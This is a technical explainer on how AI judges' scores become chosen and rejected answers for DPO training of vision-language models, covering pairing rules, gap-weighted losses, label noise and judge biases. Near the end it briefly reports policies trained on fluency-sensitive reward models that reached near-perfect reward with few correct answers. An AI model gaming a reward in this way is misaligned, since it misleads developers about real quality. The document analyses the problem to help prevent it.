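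Let $\pi_1$ be the probability that the judge reads the bar correctly in the original chart, and $\pi_2$ the probability that it does so in the edited one. Under the assumptions of the argument, the judge prefers the correct solution exactly when it reads the original correctly, so $D = \pi_1$. It changes its verdict exactly when it reads the new value correctly, so $\Delta_{\text{flip}} = \pi_2$. Subtracting gives

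$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (D - \text{VGS}) - \Delta_{\text{null}}.$$

The left-hand side is how much harder the edit made the image to read. VisualPRM-8B, a judge trained to score reasoning steps, had an average detection rate of 0.85 and an average VGS of 0.57. Changes after harmless re-encoding account for 0.03 of the 0.28 difference, and missed edits account for the other 0.25.

The derivation assumes that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading matches the claim in the text. Direct measurements found violations of this assumption in the two smallest datasets, which have 16 and 22 examples. The derivation also assumes that a judge never misreads the original as exactly the false value. This cannot hold when an attribute has only two possible values, as in two of the study's four datasets.

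Across nine judges and four datasets, the detection rate was at least as high as the VGS in 35 of 36 combinations. In six of them, the VGS was below 0.20 while the detection rate exceeded 50%, so an auditor who relied on the VGS alone would have wrongly dismissed the judge. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false solution on 22 science questions but had a VGS of 0.

This shows that judges did not ignore the image in most of the combinations, but it does not show that they judge well. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to details that it could read in the original. GPT-4o's average detection rate was 65%. The best result, 87%, came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 50%, but this measure counts ties against a judge, so the figure does not prove that it ignored the image.

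Neither measure predicted how often a judge would pick the wrong answer, which anyone building preference pairs needs to know. When the judges chose among candidate answers about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong one in 11% of cases, the lowest rate, despite its mediocre scores on both measures. VisualPRM-8B had the second-highest VGS in the study but picked a wrong answer in 42% of cases, and Llama-3.2-Vision did so in 71%. Khanbayov and Kurban had only eight judges in this comparison, too few to rule out that one of the measures would be informative in a larger sample.

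## How are a judge's scores turned into chosen and rejected answers?

A judge typically scores several answers to the same prompt, but DPO trains on two at a time. A developer therefore needs a pairing rule to decide which answers to pair and which pairs to leave out. The standard DPO loss ignores the size of the gap between two answers' scores, so unless the developer changes the loss, that gap can affect training only through the pairing rule.

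### The VLFeedback pipeline

Li and colleagues built VLFeedback, the dataset that GPT-4V labelled, from 82,385 instructions drawn from ten existing sources. About half came from two collections in which GPT models had written questions from text descriptions of images. Another 22,393 covered specialised material, such as medical images and pictures containing a lot of text, and 14,741 were difficult or misleading questions meant to test robustness. The rest were 687 academic tasks and only 2,127 red-team requests (2.6% of all instructions), which were meant to provoke harmful answers.

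GPT-4V's rubric describes each grade from 1 to 5. For visual faithfulness, a 5 means the answer reflects the image accurately, a 3 means it may contain subtle inaccuracies, and a 1 means it does not match the image. An answer that scores 3 may therefore contain a hallucination and still become the chosen answer in a pair.

Li and colleagues averaged each answer's ratings for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics with equal weight, then compared every pair of answers to the same instruction. $K$ answers give $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers, the minimum per instruction, give six. In each comparison, the answer with the higher average was chosen and the other rejected. They discarded ties, which left about 399,400 pairs. Exactly four answers per instruction would have produced 494,310 comparisons, which suggests that roughly a fifth were ties.

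Ties are common because the three ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so their average can take only 13 values, each a third of a point apart. The ethics rating seldom separates two answers, since 11 of the 12 models averaged above 4 on it. Helpfulness and faithfulness therefore decide the order on an ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best way to combine the three ratings.

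### Different rules for the same four answers

Suppose that GPT-4V gives four answers these ratings:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Faithfulness | Ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.67 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.00 |

Averaging ranks A above B even though B is more faithful to the image, because A's two-point lead on helpfulness outweighs its one-point deficit on faithfulness. The pairs that reach DPO depend on the rule (the chosen answer comes first):

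| Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All pairs | A > B, A > C, A > D, B > C, B > D, C > D |
| Best against worst | A > D |
| Gap of at least 1 | A > D, B > D |
| Chosen answer averages at least 4 | A > B, A > C, A > D, B > C, B > D |
| Chosen answer scores at least 4 on faithfulness | B > C, B > D |

Using all six pairs gets the most training data from each prompt, but two of them don't help reduce hallucination. A > B rewards the less faithful answer, and C > D compares two equally unfaithful ones. At the first training step, every pair has the same weight in DPO's gradient, so the net push on an answer is the number of pairs in which it is chosen minus the number in which it is rejected. This is +3 for A, +1 for B, −1 for C and −3 for D, so B still gains at first. The six pairs are also not independent evidence, since GPT-4V can get three labels wrong by badly overrating A.

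Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest keeps only the pair with the widest gap in score. In this example, A and D differ by three points on helpfulness and by one on faithfulness, so the preference mostly reflects helpfulness rather than hallucination.

A minimum gap protects against random variation in the judge's scores. Suppose an answer's average rating fluctuates around its true value with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently for each answer. If two answers truly differ by 0.33, like A and B, the judge will rank them wrongly about 32% of the time. If they differ by 1.33, like A and D, this falls to about 3%. A judge that only names the better answer provides no gap to filter on. SPA-VL, a safety dataset, used such a judge and had it compare the answers in both orders instead.

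A minimum score for the chosen answer guards against cases where all four answers are bad. The best of them still beats the worst, perhaps by a wide gap, so without the minimum, DPO would make a bad answer more likely.

If the chosen answer must score at least 4 on faithfulness, only B qualifies. This removes the pair A > B but does not add B > A, because A still has the higher average. The order of the steps also matters when pairing the best answer with the worst. A developer who forms the pair first gets A > D, rejects it because A scores only 3 on faithfulness, and has no pair left for that prompt. Applying the faithfulness minimum before choosing the best answer gives B > D.

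Training the model to prefer B to A requires ranking the answers by faithfulness alone. That gives B > A, B > C, B > D, A > C and A > D, with C and D tied. The drawback is that a one-line answer with nothing false in it would beat a detailed, useful answer with one small mistake. Some methods are stricter and use an answer as the chosen one only if it contains no hallucinations.

All of these rules depend on the judge's ratings, which can be wrong. Li and colleagues publish two pairs on which every human annotator disagreed with GPT-4V. In one, the annotators agreed that there was an analogue clock with a white frame on the wall. GPT-4V gave the answer that denied this 5 on all three criteria, and gave the correct answer 1 for faithfulness and an average of 3.67. The gap of 1.33 equals the gap between A and D, and this mislabelled pair would pass every minimum in the table.

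In the other pair, GPT-4V scored a long description of cows in a barn higher than a one-sentence answer, 4.00 to 2.33. It detected that the description wrongly called the picture black and white, and rated the description 3 for faithfulness. The annotators also objected that the description mentioned ear tags that were not in the picture. Requiring a faithfulness score of at least 4 would have removed this pair. Such a minimum can exclude an answer for its errors only if the judge detects them.

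### LLM-jp-4's rule

More recent recipes combine several of these rules. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) trained two Japanese and English text models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. For each prompt, they sampled four answers from the model they were about to train. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge, and took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. All the answers were therefore on-policy, whereas VLFeedback's came from a pool of models, so most of them are off-policy for any one model.

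Liu and colleagues had the judge score safety separately from other criteria. Answers to most prompts received a single helpfulness score from 1 to 10, while answers to a set of safety prompts received a safety score from 1 to 5 under separate instructions. A helpful but dangerous answer to a dangerous request therefore cannot outscore a safe but unhelpful one. The helpfulness score still combines correctness with depth, creativity and other qualities, so the judge may trade correctness for those qualities.

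For helpfulness, they kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. For safety, the top score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. The scores are whole numbers, so the safety rule accepts any pair whose better answer scores 4 or 5 and whose worse answer scores lower, such as a 4 and a 3. If all four answers scored 5 for safety, as all four do for ethics in the worked example, the prompt would yield no pair.

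When several answers shared the lowest score, Liu and colleagues drew up to two of them as rejected answers, so a prompt could yield two pairs. To limit length bias, they also dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. A similar filter would be useful for vision-language models, whose longer descriptions tend to contain more hallucinations.

These rules produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Fewer than 1% of the pairs in each set were about safety. The description includes no comparison with other thresholds, so it is evidence of what developers do but not of which settings work best.

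### How far apart should the two answers be?

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) systematically compared pairing rules on four text models with seven or eight billion parameters. The first rule paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Sampling more answers per prompt widens the contrast between the two, but as the number rose from 5 to 200, results fluctuated or declined, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct became markedly worse.

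To find out why, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt. They picked the answers closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, plus the lowest and the highest. These seven positions give 21 combinations of two, with the higher-scoring answer chosen and the lower-scoring one rejected. They trained each of the four models on each combination, 84 runs in all, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. The main measure was the length-corrected win rate against a baseline model's answers.

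The best pair in most cases had a chosen answer at $\mu+2\sigma$ and a rejected answer at $\mu-2\sigma$. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about three percentage points higher than the conventional rule. Moving the rejected answer to $\mu+\sigma$ lowered the win rate to 34.63%. No combination made a model worse than it was before DPO.

The training losses may explain these results. Pairing the highest-scoring answer as chosen with the lowest-scoring as rejected produced the lowest loss of the six combinations Xiao and colleagues tracked, but not the best model, which they take as a sign of overfitting. When the chosen answer was the highest-scoring and the rejected answer was at $\mu+2\sigma$, the loss hardly fell, presumably because the two answers were too similar for the model to learn to tell them apart.

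The warning about extreme rejected answers applies mainly to large samples. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 is on average about $2.7\sigma$ below the mean, while the lowest of four is only about $1.0\sigma$ below it. Pairing the best of four answers with the worst, as in LLM-jp-4, therefore rarely produces rejected answers as extreme as those that caused problems.

In practice, Xiao and colleagues use the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but under the same assumption it averages about $\mu-1.2\sigma$. Results with this rule improved as the number of samples grew, up to a point, so the exact position of the rejected answer may matter less than avoiding both extremes.

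In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which also reports experiments on text models, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that improving the chosen answers consistently helped when the rejected ones were held fixed, but changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference when the chosen ones were held fixed. Raising the quality of both answers while keeping the gap between them constant also improved the trained model, which indicates that the gap is not all that matters.

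They also derive the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that answer $y$ appears as the chosen answer to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one, and assume that the two answers in a pair are independent draws. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the odds that the dataset prefers $a$ to $b$ and not the reverse are

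$$\frac{\pi_w(a\mid x)\,\pi_l(b\mid x)}{\pi_w(b\mid x)\,\pi_l(a\mid x)}.$$

DPO models the logarithm of these odds as the difference between the two implicit rewards. The model therefore matches the data if the implicit reward of every answer equals $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

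With $\beta = 0.1$, if an answer is 1.5 times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, training raises its probability about 58-fold relative to an answer that is equally common in both. If the chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is 1 for every answer and the model learns nothing. If an answer is almost never chosen, how often it is rejected matters little, because its probability will be close to zero either way.

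This helps reconcile the two studies. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, moving the rejected answer from $\mu+\sigma$ to $\mu-2\sigma$ raised the win rate by more than 13 points, because the two distributions had been too similar. Once they are well separated, the choice of rejected answer matters less, and the conventional rule trailed the best one by only about three points.

The formula is an idealisation because a judge's pairs are not independent draws. A pairing rule picks both answers from the same few samples, and the chosen one always has the higher score. Pan and colleagues also prove that gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if it never appears among the candidates. This result can hold only if the model can adjust each answer's probability separately. In a real network, answers share parameters, so training on one description can make a similar,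 better one more likely. Still, DPO has no direct way to promote an accurate description if none of the samples is accurate.

Both studies measured the general quality of text answers. Their findings may not hold for hallucination, because the most instructive pair could be two nearly identical descriptions, one of which mentions an object that isn't there. Such a pair may have a small score gap, and judges make the most mistakes on pairs with small gaps.

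### Easy pairs and overfitting in vision-language models

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in vision-language models. Their main dataset, BPO, has 180,000 pairs. Its developers produced the rejected answers by weakening the image or by having a language model insert errors. Many of these errors are easy to spot, and Qiu and colleagues argue that DPO overfits to them and learns too little from subtle ones.

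Their first piece of evidence comes from pairs held out of training, which they sorted into four groups by estimated difficulty. The implicit rewards for the hard groups always stayed below those for the easy groups. This alone doesn't prove overfitting, since one would expect any model to fit easy pairs better. The side effects are stronger evidence. Plain DPO on BPO barely changed the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination, from 36.4% to 35.7%, though the descriptions did cover more objects. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 45.3% on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, and from 66.1% to 57.8% on SeedBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

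BPO's pairs have no judge scores, so Qiu and colleagues used two existing models to estimate the gaps between chosen and rejected answers. The first estimate is the difference between the two answers' CLIP similarities to the image. The second is the difference between the log-probabilities that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives them. The second estimate also reflects length, because it sums log-probabilities over all tokens and longer answers are generally less probable.

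They then split the pairs into quarters by estimated gap and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each quarter with plain DPO. The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucinated object. Before training, this figure was 54.7% on Object HalBench and 36.4% on AMBER.

| Quarter of pairs | Object HalBench, CLIP gap | Object HalBench, LLaVA gap | AMBER, CLIP gap | AMBER, LLaVA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
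| Smallest gaps | 41.3 | 46.7 | 37.6 | 35.4 |
| Second | 43.0 | 42.3 | 37.5 | 32.3 |
| Third | 51.0 | 48.3 | 37.9 | 30.5 |
| Largest gaps | 52.7 | 46.3 | 38.9 | 32.4 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the second quarter works best and that the benefit shrinks as the gap grows. They suggest that the first quarter contains noisy pairs, including some in which the rejected answer is correct. The table only partly supports this. The clearest pattern is in the first column, where the pairs with the smallest CLIP gaps helped most and those with the largest hardly helped. On AMBER, the CLIP gap made almost no difference, and with the LLaVA gap the third quarter did best. The Object HalBench figures move in steps of a third of a point, which implies 300 responses per test and a margin of error of nearly six points, so the smaller differences there may be due to chance.

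Qiu and colleagues tried deleting the easiest 10%, 25% and 50% of pairs and retraining with plain DPO. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with a hallucination was 39.0%, 38.3% and 42.7% respectively, compared with 43.3% for the full dataset. Accuracy on GQA recovered somewhat, to between 53% and 56%, but accuracy on SeedBench fell further, to between 50% and 52%. Deleting easy pairs evidently removed some useful information as well.

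### Adjusting the loss to the gap

DA-DPO keeps every pair and changes $\beta$ instead. Qiu and colleagues convert each of the two gap estimates to a scale from 0 to 1, with values near 1 for the largest gaps. They combine the results $\hat{c}$ (from CLIP) and $\hat{m}$ (from LLaVA) into a multiplier,

$$\hat{\beta} = 1 + \frac{a_c\,\hat{c} + a_m\,\hat{m}}{a_c + a_m},$$

where $a_c$ and $a_m$ are the shares of training pairs that each model orders correctly. The loss multiplies the usual $\beta$ of 0.2 by $\hat{\beta}$, so the effective value ranges from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest.

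This reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination to 28.0%, with nearly the same coverage of objects as plain DPO. It also restored most of the lost accuracy, to 59.8% on GQA and 64.8% on SeedBench. The plain DPO figures for this model come from weights that BPO's developers released, so the two runs may differ in other ways. Qiu and colleagues trained both versions themselves for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a stronger model from 2024. Its hallucination rate fell from 70.4% to 59.0% with plain DPO and to 51.8% with DA-DPO. But the share of objects covered also fell, from 74.8% to 66.5% with plain DPO and 64.1% with DA-DPO, so some of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects.

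DA-DPO also helped with pairs that a judge had labelled. Trained on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an AMBER rate of 34.5% with plain DPO and 29.7% with DA-DPO. On Object HalBench, the two methods differed by less than one point.

*MM-RLHF* applies the same idea to scores from a reward model. Training uses every pair of answers that the human annotators ranked differently. A pair ranked first and fourth usually has a larger gap than one ranked third and fourth, and *MM-RLHF* argues that plain DPO wastes this information by treating the two alike. Its Dynamic Reward Scaling takes the gap $\delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ from the critique-based reward model and sets

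$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\text{ori}}\big(1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big).$$

The starting value $\beta_{\text{ori}}$ is 0.1, $w$ sets the largest possible increase, and $k$ sets how quickly $\beta$ approaches its maximum as the gap grows. With $w = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, for example, a gap of 0.2 gives $\beta = 0.109$ and a gap of 3 gives 0.148. The limit of 0.15 keeps a very large gap from dominating training, which is sensible because a reward model's scores can be extreme. If the reward model scores the annotators' rejected answer higher, $\delta$ is negative and $\beta$ stays at its minimum of 0.1, but the pair still trains the policy towards the annotators' choice.

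Both methods raise $\beta$ for pairs with large gaps, but *MM-RLHF* says that this gives those pairs more influence, and Qiu and colleagues say that it gives them less. Either can be true, depending on the stage of training. A pair's influence on the policy is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)$, where $D = \Delta_w - \Delta_l$ is the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected answer. At the start, $D = 0$ and this expression equals $\beta/2$, so doubling $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the influence. But a higher $\beta$ also makes the pair's loss level off sooner as $D$ grows. The influence is the same for both values of $\beta$ at $D \approx 4.4$, and by $D = 10$ it is less than a third as large with $\beta = 0.4$ as with $\beta = 0.2$.

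A large-gap pair therefore has more influence early in training and less later. Qiu and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of easy pairs grew more slowly than under plain DPO, which suggests that the later effect mattered more in their runs. The average multiplier is about 1.5, so DA-DPO also trains with a higher $\beta$ overall, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. That alone could preserve general abilities, which would explain part of their result more simply. A plain DPO run with $\beta = 0.3$ would show how much the difficulty estimates add.

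The estimates can also fail to distinguish a difficult pair from a mislabelled one. If CLIP and LLaVA both score the rejected answer higher, the gap is negative and DA-DPO treats the pair as very hard, even if the label is wrong. Results can also depend heavily on which models produce the estimates. Qiu and colleagues describe performance as similar across several combinations, but replacing the original CLIP model with a larger one lowered SeedBench accuracy from 64.8% to 56.2%, below plain DPO, while replacing both models raised it to 65.5%.

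### Writing answers to produce a particular gap

Filtering and weighting are limited to the reward gaps that already exist between the sampled answers. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations*, control the gap by rewriting the answers. Their method, Topic-level Preference Rewriting (TPR), treats a response as a set of topics, samples alternatives for a topic from the model itself, and substitutes selected alternatives into the response.

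A model might describe a kitchen's table, window and sink, and its alternatives for the sink might include an accurate statement, one that gets the position slightly wrong, and one that invents a second sink. A developer can put the accurate statement in the chosen answer and either error in the rejected one, keeping the table and window descriptions the same in both. The pair with the invented sink is easier than the pair with the wrong position. He et al. make the rejected answers progressively harder in this way, so that the model learns from obvious errors before subtle ones.

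Rewriting reportedly reduces hallucination on Object HalBench by up to 93% and outperforms earlier methods by about 20% on average. The 93% is a relative reduction in the best case, so a model that started at 50% would end at 3.5%. Rewriting also produces pairs whose answers differ mainly in the statement at issue, so the label is less likely to reflect length or style. The method still needs a reliable way to tell which alternative is accurate, and at the hardest level it has to detect the small visual errors that judges often miss.

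## What happens to the trained model when the judge is wrong?

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Random mistakes partly cancel out, so the trained model still learns the right preferences, but more weakly. If the judge consistently favours an irrelevant feature such as length, its mistakes add up and the model learns to favour it too.

### Random errors

Suppose that a correct judge would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and that random errors then flip a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels. A ends up as the chosen answer if a label in its favour survives or a label against it flips, so the probability becomes

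$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this gives $p' = 0.74$. With enough data, DPO's margin (the difference between the two implicit rewards) matches the log-odds of the labels, $\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$. The errors therefore reduce the margin from 2.20 to 1.05, so the model still learns to prefer A, but about half as strongly.

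The direction of the preference stays the same for any error rate $\varepsilon$ below 50%, because $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. More data can make up for the weaker signal. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) estimates that a version of DPO corrected for random errors needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to guarantee the same quality, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate and 25 times at 40%. The proof covers a simplified class of models, so these figures are only a rough guide.

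The calculation also assumes many comparisons of similar answers. But a judge usually labels each pair once, and a large model can memorise individual wrong labels. *ROPO* (2024) reports that when 20% or 40% of the labels in a summarisation dataset were wrong, DPO generally did worse after a second or third pass through the data than after the first.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Two variants of DPO build the error rate into the loss. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ the loss on the same pair with the labels swapped. The conservative loss, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a weighted average of the two:

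$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w).$$

This treats every label as having a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of being correct, which is why people also call it label smoothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the modelled preference probability is 80%. Above that margin, training pushes it back down, so no single label can make the model extremely confident.

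The robust loss, by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the swapped term instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random label flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Each label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging cancels the terms for the wrong order and multiplies the term for the right order by $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. Dividing by the denominator, which is also $1-2\varepsilon$, removes this factor.

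Both losses assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the answers contain, and that the developer knows or can estimate $\varepsilon$. They do different things to the preference in the example:

| Labels and loss | Fitted preference for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, DPO | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 20% flipped, DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 20% flipped, conservative loss | 0.64 | 0.59 |
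| 20% flipped, robust loss | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Label errors weaken the preference, and the conservative loss weakens it further. This loss may help against memorised labels, but it does not recover the original preference. The robust loss does recover it, but relies on most of the labels being correct. It also pushes harder than DPO on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and that push never falls to zero, however large the margin becomes.

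### What random flips do to trained models

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large, a small text model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, DPO's average reward was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with 40% of the labels flipped. On the same noisy labels, the conservative loss reached 0.83 and the robust loss 0.99.

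The robust loss did less well in a larger, more recent test. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports training a text model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a reward model scored this model's answer higher than the answer from the same model trained by DPO on the original labels, so 50 means equal quality.

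| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative loss | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust loss | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two methods estimate the reliability of each label separately. RW-DPO, by Luo and colleagues, first trains with ordinary DPO and then identifies labels that the resulting policy strongly contradicts. It gives these labels less weight and can reverse them. PLC-DPO also uses the policy's margins, but mixes the loss for each label with the loss for its reverse.

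Both methods beat DPO even when Luo and colleagues flipped no labels (52.8 for RW-DPO and 53.8 for PLC-DPO). The original labels may contain errors, but better detection of wrong labels can't explain the whole gain. PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO, even though its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than by chance, while RW-DPO's were about twice as accurate as chance. Some of the gain probably comes from keeping the policy from fitting any label too closely.

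Other experiments differ on how much random errors matter. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% lowered DPO's win rate only from 83.0% to 79.6%. The conservative method scored about ten points lower throughout. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports a larger effect. In one of its settings, DPO's win rate over the starting model fell from 85.4% with the original labels to 80.4% with 20% flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped.

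In *CompassDPO*'s (2026) tests on safety preferences, the conservative and robust losses both slowed the decline as the share of flipped labels rose to 30%, but neither stopped it. The conservative loss therefore helps in some settings and hurts in others. All of these experiments used text models.

### Abstaining on close calls

A judge's errors are most common when two answers are almost equally good, and those are also the hardest errors to correct afterwards. Luo and colleagues calculate how well anyone could tell whether a single label is flipped, even if they knew the true margin $d$ between the answers. If a flip is as likely as not beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

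$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a preference label is wrong is 27% for a score margin of 1 and 5% for a margin of 3. Leaving out a close pair can therefore be safer than repairing its label. Two ways to filter out such pairs are to require a minimum score gap and to drop any pair on which repeated judgements disagree.

Discarding pairs with similar scores (abstention) can hurt hallucination training, because it can remove the near-identical pairs that may be the most instructive. It also doesn't catch confident mistakes, such as the wrong labels that result when a judge consistently gives longer answers much higher scores.

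### Why more data does not fix a systematic error

Suppose the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs and shorter in the rest, and a judge always picks the longer one. This judge is right 80% of the time, the same as a judge that makes random errors on 20% of pairs. But it mislabels every pair in which the shorter answer is better, and no others. Ten times as many pairs would contain ten times as many wrong labels, all training the model to write longer answers.

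DPO's derivation gives the same result more generally. Suppose that a judge scores each answer at $r + b$, where $r$ is its true quality and $b$ is the amount by which the judge overrates it. If the judge's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\,b(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, if the judge overrates an answer by 0.3, the optimal policy makes it about 20 times as probable as it should be, relative to the other answers. More data brings the trained policy closer to this biased optimum.

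Luo and colleagues measured the difference in simulations where they knew the true preference, which they represented as a direction in feature space. With random flips, the direction DPO learned was on average about 22 degrees from the true one. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error grew to about 34 degrees. The robust loss did not reduce the error in either case, because it corrects the strength of the learned preferences and not their direction.

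RW-DPO reduced the larger error only to about 32 degrees. It flags labels that conflict with the policy's preferences, so it misses many wrong labels when the policy has learned the judge's bias.

A human audit can reveal such a bias if the auditors look beyond overall accuracy. By relabelling 400 randomly chosen pairs, they can estimate the judge's accuracy to within about four percentage points. The judge that always picks the longer answer would score about 80%, which seems acceptable. Splitting the sample by whether the longer or shorter answer is better would show that the judge is right on every pair where the longer one is better and wrong on all of the roughly 80 where the shorter one is. The same check works for any feature the auditors think to measure.

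### Length, detail and plausible text

Length is the best-documented bias in models trained by DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study by Park and colleagues in which answers kept getting longer during training, even after their true win rate had stopped improving. In their own experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward better in smaller models and in models that training had moved less far from the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity learns the simplest feature that separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

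A developer can drop pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, as in LLM-jp-4, or add a length correction to the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues tried the correction on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and it improved length-adjusted results. But quality still fell when training went too far, and the correction may even have made this worse. The model was evidently exploiting other features besides length.

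For answers about images, the amount of detail may matter more than length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' accuracy when the correct answer was the more informative of a pair and when it was the less informative. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o's accuracy was 58.6 percentage points lower when the correct answer was less informative. Making the answers equally long reduced the difference to 45.5 points, so controlling for length would remove less than a quarter of the bias toward informative answers.

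A judge's usual accuracy can hide the problem. In another benchmark that Zou and colleagues used, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and judges scored above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to half, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. The share could easily be high in hallucination pairs too, because an invented object makes an answer wrong but more detailed.

The judges often answered the original question correctly when asked it directly, but then preferred the wrong answer when judging. Zou and colleagues therefore have the judge first correct both candidate answers against the image, then compare each candidate with the corrected version. This reduced the bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

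Trained reward models can pick up a similar shortcut. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that multimodal reward models learn patterns in the text that predict the right label on data like their training set but fail on other data. A developer who tests a judge only on held-out pairs from the same dataset may not notice this failure.

These studies measured judges, so they don't show how much a policy trained on the judges' labels would hallucinate. Khanbayov and Kurban cite work on text-only reasoning in which reward models responded to fluency instead of checking the reasoning, and the policies trained on them reached near-perfect reward with few correct answers. A vision-language policy could similarly learn to write convincing descriptions without getting better at checking them against the image.

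### Position

A judge that sees two answers together may favour the first or the second because of its position. Suppose it picks the first answer on 20% of pairs regardless of content and judges the rest correctly. If the developer puts the answers in random order, the judge will be wrong on half of those pairs, a random error rate of 10% overall. But if one model's answers always come first, the judge will systematically favour that model, and DPO will teach the policy to imitate it.

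Judging each pair in both orders solves position bias but doubles the number of judgements. If a verdict depends only on position, the preferred answer changes when the order is swapped, and the developer can drop the pair. Swapping has no effect on a preference for length or detail, because the longer answer is still longer. Judges that score each answer separately do not have position bias.

### Preference for related models

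Judges also tend to favour their own answers. When the candidates include the judge's answers, as they did in VLFeedback, those answers are more likely to become the chosen answers in preference pairs. If all candidates come from the policy, the judge may still favour whichever answer most resembles its own.

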